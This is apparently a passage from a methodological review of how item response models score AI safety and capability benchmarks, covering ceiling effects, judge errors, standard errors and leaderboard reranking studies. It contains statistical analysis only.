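Near the top of the leaderboard, the direction of a gap becomes uncertain too. If one system has three failures and another has one, they score 99.7% and 99.9%, and under the same simple assumptions the gap is 1.10 logits with a standard error of 1.16. If the systems share no failure, the exact paired test has four split items, meaning items that one system passes and the other fails. Four tosses of a fair coin give a result at least as uneven as 3 to 1 in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes, so p = 0.625. If the first system also fails the item that the second one fails, two split items remain and p = 0.5.

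The table shows how many failures the less safe system must have for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in the exact test, when the systems share no failures.

| Failures, safer system | Failures needed, other system | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% and 99.4% |
| 1 | 8 | 99.9% and 99.2% |
| 3 | 12 | 99.7% and 98.8% |
| 10 | 23 | 99.0% and 97.7% |

These thresholds apply to one pair chosen in advance. The 67 systems form 2,211 pairs, so a reader who searches all of them for differences will find some by chance.

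A system that scores above 95% on 1,000 items has failed at most 49 of them. That leaves 50 possible scores for 67 systems, so at least 17 systems must have the same score as another system. The 2PL can still give tied systems different abilities, because it weights each failure by the item's estimated discrimination.

More prompts would make it easier to detect a difference between systems. If the true failure rates were 0.3% and 0.1% and the systems failed different items, there would be about four split items per 1,000 prompts. An evaluator would need about 30 split items, or about 7,500 prompts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaiyom and colleagues report that the full collection contains 38,961 attacks, so a longer test is possible, though expensive.

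### How judging errors can exceed the failure counts

A longer test doesn't help if the judges make too many mistakes. Suppose they wrongly mark 1% of safe replies as unsafe. A perfectly safe system would then have about 10 recorded failures in 1,000 replies, give or take 3. If one system really has one failure and another has three, and the mistakes are independent, the less safe system would have fewer recorded failures about 29% of the time, and the two would tie about 8% of the time.

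Missed failures matter less here than safe replies marked unsafe, because there are far more safe replies. If the judges overlooked 1% of unsafe replies, 43 failures would usually still be recorded as 42 or 43.

The top scores show that the judges did not make such mistakes at a uniform 1% rate. At that rate, even a perfectly safe system would have at most one recorded failure in only about 1 of every 2,000 evaluations. But the rate may differ between systems. A short refusal is easy to grade, while judges are more likely to disagree about a long reply that discusses a dangerous subject responsibly. If judges wrongly mark down 0.1% of one system's replies and 1% of another's, two perfectly safe systems would have about 1 and 10 recorded failures. An exact test would give p = 0.012 for this difference, even though it would come entirely from the grading.

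Judges can also fail to return a usable grade. Kaiyom and colleagues tested four possible judges on the replies that had caused the most trouble, which were DBRX Instruct's on HarmBench. GPT-4o graded all of them, Llama 3.1 405B graded 99.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 72.8%, mostly because it refused to assess harmful text. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Llama for the leaderboard. At Llama's rate, two replies in 1,000 would still go ungraded, which equals the difference between a system with one recorded failure and a system with three. Replies from safer systems probably go ungraded less often.

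Correct grades still describe only one set of prompts. A compilation of HELM results, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), shows how little a lead on Anthropic Red Team may carry over to other prompts:

| System | Anthropic Red Team | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.66 |

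The system with the best score on Anthropic Red Team has the worst score on HarmBench. Stretching the top of the Anthropic Red Team scale would widen the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, even though they rank in the opposite order on HarmBench, where they are 33 points apart.

### Standard errors near the ceiling

For an item with a discrimination of 1, the information is P(1 − P). When P is close to 1, this is close to 1 − P, the chance of failure. The total information about a very safe system is therefore roughly the number of failures the model predicts for it. If the model predicts one failure in 1,000 items, the whole benchmark provides about as much information as four items that the system has a 50% chance of passing.

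The maximum-likelihood standard error is therefore about 0.3 for 10 expected failures, 1 for one expected failure, and 3.2 for 0.1 expected failures. It grows without limit as the expected number of failures approaches zero.

Spagliardi and colleagues used a different formula:

SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ a²P(1 − P)).

The 1 inside the root comes from the standard normal prior and keeps the standard error from exceeding 1. That cap is reasonable if the prior is right, but most of these systems have abilities far out in the prior's tail.

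The next table compares three ways of scoring the same answers to 1,000 identical items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Each entry gives the estimated ability and its standard error.

| Failures | Maximum likelihood | Warm's method | MAP, standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 ± 0.16 | 3.09 ± 0.16 | 3.03 ± 0.15 |
| 10 | 4.60 ± 0.32 | 4.55 ± 0.31 | 4.24 ± 0.26 |
| 3 | 5.81 ± 0.58 | 5.65 ± 0.54 | 4.84 ± 0.34 |
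| 1 | 6.91 ± 1.00 | 6.50 ± 0.82 | 5.09 ± 0.38 |
| 0 | no finite estimate | 7.60 ± 1.42 | 5.25 ± 0.40 |

At 43 failures, the methods agree. With one failure, the MAP standard error is only 0.38, compared with 1.00 for maximum likelihood. The prior adds some information, but most of the reduction occurs because the prior lowers the ability estimate to 5.09. At that ability, the model predicts about six failures instead of one, and the standard error formula counts those expected failures as information.

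The same thing happens in the study. At a MAP estimate, the pull of the prior has to balance the pull of the answers, which with a standard normal prior means that

Σ a(1 − P) − Σ a(1 − x) = θ,

where x is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. The first sum is the expected number of failures and the second is the recorded number, both weighted by discrimination. For the top system, at 6.06, the expected total therefore exceeds the recorded total by 6.06. If the relevant discriminations average about 1, the model expects six more failures than the system had.

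In this simple case, the prior narrows the gaps between systems at the top. The systems with one and three failures are 1.10 apart under maximum likelihood and 0.25 apart under MAP. The wide range in the study therefore more likely comes from differences between the items than from the prior on ability. The prior has a worse effect on the stated precision than on the gaps.

When a system has no failures, its estimated ability depends almost entirely on the prior. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the estimate from 5.25 ± 0.40 to 6.43 ± 0.73, and widening it to 3 gives 7.14 ± 1.05. The system's answers are the same in all three cases, and they show only that its ability is high.

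Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, found a similar dependence in real data from a five-question section of a law school admission test. On Choi's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 (complete mastery), people with perfect scores were placed at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method. In Choi's simulated 20-item tests, MAP estimates, which use a prior, had a smaller average error than maximum-likelihood estimates in all 20 repetitions. That is a good reason to use a prior for a broad range of test-takers, but it doesn't show that the prior can place perfect scorers accurately.

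### What Warm's weighted likelihood changes

The table's third column uses a method that Thomas Warm proposed in 1989. It multiplies the likelihood by a weight that offsets most of the bias in maximum likelihood estimates. In the 1PL and 2PL, the weight is the square root of the total information. With identical items, this is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a failure to the counts, so a system with no failures gets ln(1000.5/0.5) = 7.60.

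The estimate is finite, but its standard error can exceed 1. *Insight orientation scale*, an analysis of a workplace questionnaire, shows the same pattern in human answers. At 20 points out of 28, the standard error of a person's estimate was 0.57. At 27 points, it was 1.09 under maximum likelihood and 0.97 under Warm's method. At 28 points, maximum likelihood gave no estimate, while Warm's method gave 6.58 with a standard error of 1.60.

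Warm's method does not separate systems that maximum likelihood could not. The estimated ability gap between a system with one failure and a system with three becomes 0.85, with a standard error of 0.98. The method also assumes that the item parameters are known. Fink and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues showing that the method is biased when those parameters are estimated.

On a long enough test, maximum-likelihood, Warm and Bayesian estimates converge, so the choice of method stops mattering. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) sets out the conditions for this, one of which is that the test grows by adding comparable items. A benchmark with 1,000 items is long enough for a system with 43 failures, but it gives so little information about a system with one failure that the choice of method still matters.

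### Why dividing the gap by its standard error can mislead

Spagliardi and colleagues do not test whether pairs of systems differ. A reader could do so with a Wald test, which divides the gap between two systems by its standard error. Near a ceiling, however, this test can become weaker as the evidence for a difference grows (the Hauck–Donner effect).

Suppose system B fails 20 of 1,000 items and shares none of those failures with system A. The table shows how the maximum likelihood estimates change as A's failures fall from three to zero, with identical items.

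| A's failures | Gap | Standard error | Wald z | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.62 | 3.08 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 0.74 | 3.12 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 3.02 | 1.03 | 2.94 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | undefined | 0.000002 |

The exact test gives stronger evidence at each step. The Wald z rises slightly and then falls, because the standard error grows faster than the gap. When A has no failures, the Wald test gives no result, even though this is the clearest case in the table.

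A large standard error at the ceiling therefore means that we can't tell from the data how far above the ceiling a system's ability lies, but the difference between two systems may still be real. The exact test avoids this problem because it only compares how often the systems failed. A likelihood-ratio test also works better than a Wald test because it doesn't depend on the curvature of the likelihood at an extreme estimate.

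### Item parameters held fixed

All the standard errors so far treat the item parameters as known. On Anthropic Red Team, those parameters were estimated from very few failures. Each of the 67 highest-scoring systems failed fewer than 50 items, so on average fewer than 3.4 of these systems failed a given item. The remaining evidence about an item's difficulty and discrimination comes from the ten other systems.

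Random errors in item difficulty add little uncertainty to ability estimates. Suppose ten hard items supply almost all the information about a very safe system, and the errors in their difficulties are independent, each with a standard error of 0.6. Together they contribute an uncertainty of 0.6/√10 = 0.19 to the system's estimated ability, which would raise a standard error of 1.00 to only 1.02. Some of the error also cancels when comparing two systems that took the same items.

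Errors in discrimination matter more. One failure on an item with an estimated discrimination of 3 lowers a system's weighted total as much as three failures on items with a discrimination of 1. When systems have only a few failures each, their ranking can depend on a single discrimination estimate. Discrimination is often overestimated in samples of this size, which also makes the standard errors too small.

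The 2PL can also give too little weight to an unusual failure. If the highest-ranked system is the only one to fail an item, the item seems to have little connection with ability, so the fit gives it a low discrimination. The failure then barely lowers the system's estimated ability. This is reasonable if the grade was a mistake, but the system may have a dangerous weakness that no other system shares, which a safety evaluator would want to see. The evaluator could probably tell which is the case by reading the reply, but not from the item's discrimination.

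Analysts can account for uncertainty in the item parameters when they estimate abilities. Besides Bayesian averaging, Fink and colleagues tested a correction that treats each estimated parameter as the true value plus a systematic error and a random error, and adjusts the ability estimate for both. Spagliardi and colleagues used neither method, so their standard errors omit this uncertainty.

### What the fit checks can detect

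Spagliardi and colleagues checked how well the 2PL reproduced each item's safety rate, the share of systems that answered it safely. On Anthropic Red Team, the predicted and observed rates typically differed by 0.008, or about 0.6 of a system out of 77. They point out that this check used the same data as the fit, not new answers.

Even as a check on old answers, it can't show that systems differ. If all 77 systems were equally safe and the model predicted each item's observed pass rate for every system, the error would be exactly zero. An unpenalized maximum-likelihood fit of the 2PL would also have zero error whenever its estimates are finite, because the best-fitting difficulty makes an item's expected number of passes equal the observed number.

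The check would also miss large errors for a single system. If the model predicts six too many failures for the top system, that system's predicted failure rate is too high by an average of 0.006 per item. Averaged over 77 systems, this raises an item's predicted failure rate by only 0.00008.

The second piece of evidence is a rank correlation between abilities and safety scores of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The abilities therefore broadly follow the percentages, but the correlation is little help in judging the order at the top. With 77 systems, completely reversing the order of the 19 safest would still leave a correlation of 0.97. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the abilities rank the systems better than the percentages do, because the two rankings would be identical.

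The study also compared percentages and abilities calculated from random subsets of items. On Anthropic Red Team, rankings from 260 random items correlated with the full-benchmark safety scores at 0.96 on average when they used percentages and 0.91 when they used abilities. This comparison favours percentages because the full-benchmark ranking is also based on them, but it provides no evidence that the 2PL extracts more information from the same answers.

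The 2PL was more useful for choosing items. With 51 items, adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.91 on held-out systems, while percentages from 51 random items reached 0.78. This is good evidence that adaptive selection serves the study's main purpose, which is to test systems with fewer items. But the correlations measure the broad order of ten systems at a time, so they don't validate small gaps among the safest ones.

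Predicting individual answers is a tougher test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a 1PL fitted to 80% of the answers from 81 systems and tested on the other 20%. Given one safe and one unsafe held-out reply, the model assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe 92.4% of the time. The 1PL therefore captures real structure in these data, but most of that success could come from telling hard items from easy ones and weak systems from strong ones. To test the top of the scale, an analyst would need to repeat the check on only the safest systems and compare the model with one that gives them all the same ability. One of the 81 systems gave the same result on every item, so the page places it at the edge of the scale.

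### A new scale does not restore lost information

Choi tested whether a different scale can separate test-takers near a ceiling. Choi simulated answers from a 2PL and scored them with both a 2PL and a model whose ability scale runs from 0 to 1. Choi then raised the average ability until about a quarter of the test-takers had perfect scores. The table gives the results for the top fifth.

| Average ability | Perfect scores | Rank correlation with true ability, 2PL | Rank correlation, 0-to-1 scale | Distinct estimates, 2PL and 0-to-1 scale |
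|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 and 368 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 and 113 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43 and 43 |

Both models lost about half of their correlation with the true order and produced almost the same number of distinct estimates. People with perfect scores have identical data, so any model has to give them the same estimate. Other systems above 95% may still be distinguishable, because systems with different answers can have different abilities, but the number and pattern of their failures limit how well any model can separate them.

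Another of Choi's simulations estimated each person's expected score on a 25-item test. When everyone took the full test and the group was much more able than the one used to estimate the item parameters, the percentage correct was more accurate than the item response models. Its typical error was 0.054, compared with 0.068 for the 0-to-1 model and 0.094 for the 2PL, whose standard normal prior had pulled estimates towards the average of the earlier group. When people took only 12 easy items, the models were far more accurate, with errors of about 0.10 compared with 0.24 for the percentage. HELM gives every system the same prompts, which is when item response models help least.

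Distinguishing the top systems more precisely requires new information about them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found some in the transcripts of tasks that systems had already solved. A language model compared pairs of these transcripts, and the researchers used its judgments to predict the systems' ability on harder tasks that it had not seen. For 16 systems, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when the prediction for every system was the average ability of earlier ones. However, the method underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning systems of early 2025 by 2 to 3 units. The tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether safe replies contain similar information.

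Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* dataset, from a later HELM release with 81 systems and 995 items, keeps the intermediate grades that Spagliardi and colleagues turned into zeros. A model for graded answers could use those grades to distinguish a system whose few failures were mild from one whose failures were severe.

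## Three-parameter models on capability benchmarks: better fit, different rankings

Safety benchmarks often include too few systems to estimate item parameters well. Some public capability leaderboards include thousands of systems, enough to estimate even the three-parameter model's item parameters with little random error. The resulting ability estimates can still rank systems differently from their percentages of correct answers, and a good fit to the answers doesn't show which ranking is better.

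### Ten places in a field of thousands

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the 3PL to results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight systems. It used five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA. Each had results from about 3,900 to 5,200 systems.

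They first dropped items that more than 95% of systems passed and items whose results had a correlation below 0.1 with the total score. Fitting thousands of items at once would have been too slow, so they fitted groups of 100 or more separately. Because every system had answered every item, they could put the groups on a common scale by matching the average and spread of the systems' abilities. They estimated the item parameters from 90% of the systems and used Warm's method to estimate full-test abilities.

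Li and colleagues mainly wanted a shorter adaptive test, and theirs needs only 30 to 89 items on average. They also compared rankings by accuracy with rankings by ability, estimated from the full test. Between the two rankings, 23% of systems moved more than ten places on GSM8K, and 31% did on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues treat this as a gain, because ability estimates can separate systems with similar accuracy.

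Ten places is a small move on this leaderboard, about a quarter of a percentile among the roughly 4,200 systems that answered GSM8K. If their scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each percentage point would contain 42 systems. A system that passes half of the 1,306 items has a standard error of 1.4 points, which would span about 58 places. Many of the moves could therefore be smaller than the sampling error in the original ranking.

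The 3PL ranked system A above system B, with abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, although both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande. A did better on the harder items and B on the easier ones.

Difficulty alone would not put A ahead. In the 3PL, a pass counts towards ability with a weight of

w = a(P − c) / (P(1 − c)),

where P is the system's chance of passing the item. Take a system of ability 0 and two items with a = 1 and c = 0.25. A pass on the easy item, with b = −2, has a weight of 0.97. A pass on the hard item, with b = 2, has a weight of only 0.35, because the system could easily have guessed the answer. If all items had the same discrimination and guessing floor, A would rank below B. A's lead must come from higher discriminations or lower guessing floors on the harder items, and Li and colleagues do report that those items were more discriminating.

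In the 3PL, a system with higher ability has a better chance on every item, so A, with the higher estimated ability, should have scored higher than B on the whole benchmark, but they tied. The tie may be due to luck, or A and B may have different strengths that a single ability can't describe. In the second case, ranking A first means deciding that the skills in the harder items matter more.

### What supports the new order

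To test whether the ability ranking was stable, Li and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's items into two halves, ranked the systems on each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. The last column of the table gives the improvement in terms of test length, using the standard formula for how reliability grows as a test gets longer.

| Benchmark | Agreement between halves, accuracy | Agreement between halves, ability | Equivalent increase in test length |
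|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.943 | 0.981 | 3.1 times |
| TruthfulQA | 0.981 | 0.992 | 2.4 times |
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.993 | 2.2 times |
| HellaSwag | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.5 times |
| ARC | 0.968 | 0.977 | 1.4 times |

These gains are large compared with Lord's calculation for a ten-item test, in which knowing the item parameters exactly reduced the sampling variance by at most 15%. Benchmark items may vary much more in quality than Lord's did, which would make weighting more useful. But the paper doesn't say whether the item parameters were re-estimated for each half. If they came from the full benchmark, the weights in one half already reflected how well its items agreed with the other half, which would raise the agreement between the halves.

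A stable score can also measure the wrong thing. If some systems consistently lose marks for badly formatted answers, that effect will appear in both halves, and a score that gives it more weight could be more stable.

Results on other benchmarks are better evidence. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was 0.50 when systems were ranked by accuracy and 0.74 when they were ranked by estimated ability. For MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.90.

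These are big improvements, but they cover only two pairs of tests, and MMLU's 57 subjects alone form 1,596 pairs. The comparison also correlates accuracy with accuracy and ability with ability, so the predictor and the outcome both change. A fairer comparison would keep the outcome fixed and measure whether GSM8K ability or GSM8K accuracy better predicts the percentage correct on the MMLU questions.

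Li and colleagues also checked whether the item parameters work for new systems. They removed all 321 systems in the Mixtral family, estimated ARC's item parameters from the rest, and used short adaptive tests to predict the Mixtral systems' accuracy on the full benchmark. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for the Mixtral systems, 4.4 for systems released after April 2024, and 3.2 for a random set of held-out systems. The parameters therefore transfer fairly well, but this doesn't show that ability ranks systems better than accuracy does, because the tests were used to predict accuracy.

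The comparison with the 2PL is also inconclusive. The next table shows results for adaptive tests that stop when the standard error falls to 0.1. Ability error is the average difference between the abilities estimated from the adaptive and full tests, and accuracy error is the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Benchmark | Items, 3PL and 2PL | Ability error, 3PL and 2PL | Accuracy error, 3PL and 2PL |
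|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 and 198 | 0.155 and 0.121 | 4.8 and 2.5 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 and 61 | 0.064 and 0.078 | 2.3 and 4.9 points |
| GSM8K | 70 and 100 | 0.150 and 0.132 | 3.9 and 3.6 points |
| ARC | 89 and 135 | 0.084 and 0.076 | 3.2 and 6.8 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 and 81 | 0.157 and 0.141 | 2.0 and 3.5 points |

The 3PL needed fewer items than the 2PL on all five benchmarks and predicted accuracy better on three. The 2PL had the smaller ability error on four, but its tests were longer. Ability error also measures only how closely a short test agrees with a long one, and both could be wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that the 3PL is a flexible option but isn't necessary for every benchmark. Counting how many systems change rank between the 2PL and the 3PL would show how much the 3PL ranking depends on the guessing floor.

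### Better fit, worse item selection

An item response model with more parameters can fit the answers better and still be worse at a practical task. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL to two translated benchmarks. They used answers from 102 systems to MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and from 103 systems to their version of Global MMLU, which has 400 knowledge questions in seven languages. They divided the MMLU questions into six subject areas, which gave 53 response matrices across the two benchmarks. All the systems were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

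On the data used for fitting, the 2PL beat the 1PL in all 53 matrices, and the 3PL beat the 2PL in 43. On MMLU, the typical probability that a model gave to a system's actual answer rose from 84% with the 1PL to 88% with the other two. On MGSM, it rose from 65% to 68%. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the 2PL and 3PL have more parameters.

Dhar and colleagues then used each model to choose items. They estimated the item parameters from 80% of the systems and kept the half of items with the most information at an ability of 0. They ranked the remaining 20% of systems by their percentage correct on those items and compared this ranking with the ranking by percentage correct on the full set. The table gives the median rank correlation.

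| How the items were chosen | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL information | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| 2PL, difficulty only | 0.970 | 0.932 |
| 2PL information | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| 3PL, difficulty only | 0.972 | 0.889 |
| 3PL, difficulty and discrimination | 0.950 | 0.778 |
| 3PL information | 0.951 | 0.691 |
| Random items | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |

On Global MMLU, the 3PL fitted best, but using it to select items worked no better than selecting them at random. On MGSM, every method did well, but so did random selection, so MGSM is a weak test of how the methods differ.

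Overfitting explains only part of the decline. On the systems used for fitting, the MMLU correlations were already just 0.878 for the 2PL and 0.764 for the 3PL, and they fell by only another 0.05 and 0.07 on new systems. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the richer models select items. They select steep items more often, whereas the full-benchmark percentage counts every item equally. The selected items were also too easy. New systems' accuracy averaged 10 percentage points higher on the 2PL's items than on the full set, and 18 points higher on the 3PL's.

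The 1PL's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the half of the items it selected probably contained almost every item that could change the ranking. Each MMLU matrix had about 67 items, of which the researchers kept about 33. The 1PL's high average probability of 84% suggests that nearly all systems gave the same result on many items, and such items barely affect the ranking. The 1PL gives the most information to items with middling pass rates, so it would tend to select the items that do affect it. In a version of the test that chose items in one language and ranked systems in another, choosing items by their average pass rate, which doesn't require IRT, did as well as the 1PL, with correlations of 0.879 and 0.877 on MMLU.

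Dhar and colleagues also fitted the models differently, using variational inference for the main 1PL fits and maximum a posteriori estimation for the 2PL and 3PL. The two methods gave similar 1PL difficulties, with an average correlation of 0.93, but their 2PL discriminations had a correlation of only 0.13. The 2PL results may therefore not hold under another fitting method. However, the change in method explains at most part of the drop in the MMLU correlation. Switching from 1PL to 2PL difficulties (the "difficulty only" row) lowered the correlation by 0.07, and some of that may come from the change in method. Adding discrimination lowered it by another 0.10, with the method unchanged.

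Using full-benchmark accuracy as the target also favours the 1PL, because both weight items equally. If some questions are faulty and the 2PL correctly downweights them, a set of items chosen using the 2PL should disagree with full-benchmark accuracy, which would count as a failure in this test.

This study tests item selection. It ranks systems only by percentage correct, not by estimated ability, so it can't show whether the ability gaps or rankings in a 3PL analysis are right. The results do show that better in-sample fit is a poor reason to trust a model for another purpose.

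The paper also found that the relative difficulty of MGSM items partly stayed the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.50, but their discrimination hardly did, with a correlation of 0.10. Random error can't explain most of this inconsistency, because discrimination estimates from two separate groups of 51 systems in the same language had a correlation of 0.61. Discrimination therefore seems to depend heavily on a question's wording, so translating a test could change a ranking that weights questions by discrimination.

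### How a reanalysis replaced the top 1%

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a much larger change in rank. They analysed a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with about 4,280 systems and six benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Their preferred model, a bifactor model, assumes that each answer depends on a general ability and on one specific to the benchmark.

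They compared this model with five alternatives by repeatedly sampling a small set of items from each benchmark. The table shows four of the six models. A lower RMSEA means a closer fit. The last column gives the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of success to a held-out correct answer than to a held-out wrong one.

| Assumed abilities | RMSEA | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
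| Six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible model had the best RMSEA, AIC and BIC, but predicted held-out answers much worse than the bifactor model. The model with six unrelated abilities had the worst RMSEA but predicted as well as the bifactor model. Held-out prediction is therefore a good reason to reject the most flexible model, but it doesn't show that a general ability is a better basis for ranking than six separate ones.

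Hardy and colleagues then ranked systems by general ability. The rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.86, but only one of the about 43 systems in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%. In the bottom 1%, 64% of systems stayed there. They conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise.

Noise probably explains part of the change in rankings, since systems at the top of a long list have often been lucky. But the new score also measures something different. The leaderboard averages all six benchmarks, so a system can rise by doing especially well on one of them. Systems that used a chat template, a standard format for conversations, had an IFEval-specific ability 1.82 higher than otherwise similar systems, but their general ability was 0.22 lower. A ranking by general ability leaves out their advantage on IFEval, even if they really are better at following instructions.

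The new score also uses information other than the answers. The model predicts each system's abilities from its size, type and submitter, and uses this prediction as a prior. A tenfold increase in size raises the predicted general ability by 1.05. Suppose two systems give identical answers but one is ten times larger. If the prediction and the answers get equal weight, the larger system's estimated ability will be about 0.5 higher. Averaging over many samples of items doesn't remove this difference, because it occurs in every sample.

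This adjustment makes sense for studying how size affects ability, which was one of the paper's aims. But on a leaderboard, it would create a gap between two systems that the test had not distinguished. Scoring the same answers without the predictors would show how much of the turnover in the top 1% is due to the predictors.

### How dependent items understate error

The usual standard error assumes that items are locally independent, meaning that for a system of known ability, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Items that share a passage, a template or an answer format can break this assumption. Hardy and colleagues found leftover associations between items under all six of their models. Shuffling the items between benchmarks made the more flexible models fit only slightly worse, so the benchmark labels explain only part of the pattern.

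Suppose a test has items in groups of m, and the leftover errors within a group have a correlation of r. The variance of the ability estimate is then larger than the usual formula says by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)r.

In the earlier example, a test of 100 items had a standard error of 0.20. If the items come in 20 groups of five and r is 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large and the standard error is 0.30. For two systems whose estimated abilities are 0.7 apart, z falls from 2.5 to 1.7, so the difference is no longer significant. If the five items in each group were exact copies, r would be 1 and the standard error would be 0.45, the same as for a test of 20 items.

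Dependence between items can also distort the weights. Systems tend to pass or fail near-copies together, so each copy seems to predict the rest of the test well. The 2PL and 3PL may then overestimate the copies' discrimination, which gives the group extra weight and makes the stated standard error even smaller.

Li and colleagues checked for dependence between items by correlating the leftover errors for each pair. On HellaSwag, about 1% of pairs had an adjusted correlation above 0.2, which they consider a minor problem. If that share holds across all 5,600 items, each item has about 56 such partners. In a random selection of 41 items, each would have fewer than one on average, so dependence probably matters little for a short test but more for abilities estimated from the full test.

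Evaluators can also test standard errors by comparing scores from different sets of items. The adaptive test in the same study can stop once its standard error is 0.1 or less. If that figure is right, the short-test ability should differ from the full-test ability by no more than about 0.08 on average. With the same type of estimator for both, the average difference was 0.07 to 0.09 on TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC, but 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. The 0.1 figure therefore looks about right on the first three benchmarks and too low on the other two. One possible reason is dependence. Another is that some systems may have reached the 500-item limit before their standard error fell to 0.1.

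A newer benchmark, *GIM*, shows a larger discrepancy. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) wrote its 820 problems, which combine several kinds of reasoning. They tested 53 configurations, most of them an AI system at a particular level of reasoning effort, had five language models judge the answers, and fitted a version of the 2PL for partial credit. Most of the published 95% intervals are about ±0.05.

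The formula for those intervals counts the five judges' scores for the same problem as independent evidence. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.92, so they largely repeat one another. If all five always agreed, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Patel and colleagues also scored each configuration separately on the 615 public problems and the 205 private ones. If the intervals were right and the two sets had similar problems, a configuration's two ability estimates would typically differ by about 0.04. The median difference was 0.13, about three times as large. Intervals that matched this variation would be about ±0.16 for the full benchmark, and two configurations would need to differ by about 0.23 for the difference to be significant. The researchers advise readers not to make much of gaps below about 0.1, but that threshold seems too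 low.

### When ability and accuracy nearly agree

GIM's intervals look too narrow, but its ranking is easier to defend because it stays close to the raw scores. Across the 47 configurations that Patel and colleagues report, ability estimates and raw means correlated at about 0.99. They present this as evidence that the IRT model doesn't create a new ranking.

On GSM8K, ability and accuracy also had a correlation of 0.99, yet Li and colleagues emphasized the changes in rank. The number of systems partly explains the contrast. With a rank correlation of exactly 0.99, a typical system would move about 2 places among 47 systems and about 170 places among 4,200. Nearly every GSM8K system would then have moved more than ten places, but only 23% did. The two GSM8K rankings must therefore agree more closely than 0.99 suggests, unless the 23% refers only to the 420 test systems. Either way, the number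 of systems that move ten places is hard to interpret without knowing how many were ranked.

GIM changes some ranks for a reason that readers can check. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer in 2.3% of attempts because of technical problems. Counting those attempts as wrong ranked it lower at that setting than at the next one down. Treating them as missing and adjusting for the difficulty of the remaining items ranked it higher. The argument for this change relies on the record of failed attempts, not on an estimate of which items are most discriminating.

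The ability estimates also change little when one configuration is left out. The researchers removed each of the 47 configurations in turn, re-estimated the item parameters, and scored the removed configuration. Its estimated ability changed by a median of 0.024 and a maximum of 0.063. This test is slightly easy because other settings of the same system often remained in the data.

### Testing a changed ranking

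Only the pairs of systems that two rankings order differently can show which ranking predicts better, because the rankings make the same prediction about every other pair. In the reanalysis by Hardy and colleagues, Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.66, so about 17% of pairs changed order. Suppose the old ranking correctly predicted the winner on a new benchmark for 85% of all pairs and the new ranking for 88%. The new ranking would then be right about 10 of every 17 reordered pairs, or 59%. It would be better than the old ranking but still wrong about the other 7. Because each system appears in many pairs, an analyst should calculate the uncertainty by resampling systems instead of pairs.

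New items can test whether system A is really more able than system B on WinoGrande. If it is, A should get a higher percentage of similar new items right. If the two tie again, and A again does better on the hard items and worse on the easy ones, then their different strengths are real but a single ability score describes them poorly. The new items should not include near-copies of old ones, because those could reproduce errors in the original scores and make the scores look accurate.

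An analyst can use new systems to test whether the item weights apply beyond the systems that produced them. Li and colleagues removed a whole family, Mixtral. This is a harder test than a random split because, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base systems. To compare rankings, the analyst would then check whether estimated ability or accuracy better predicts how the removed systems perform on another task.

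Comparing both rankings with the same outside measure gives the most independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues did this for seven systems using people's votes, and Hofmann and colleagues used results on a second benchmark. For a coding benchmark, the measure could be how often developers accept a system's changes.

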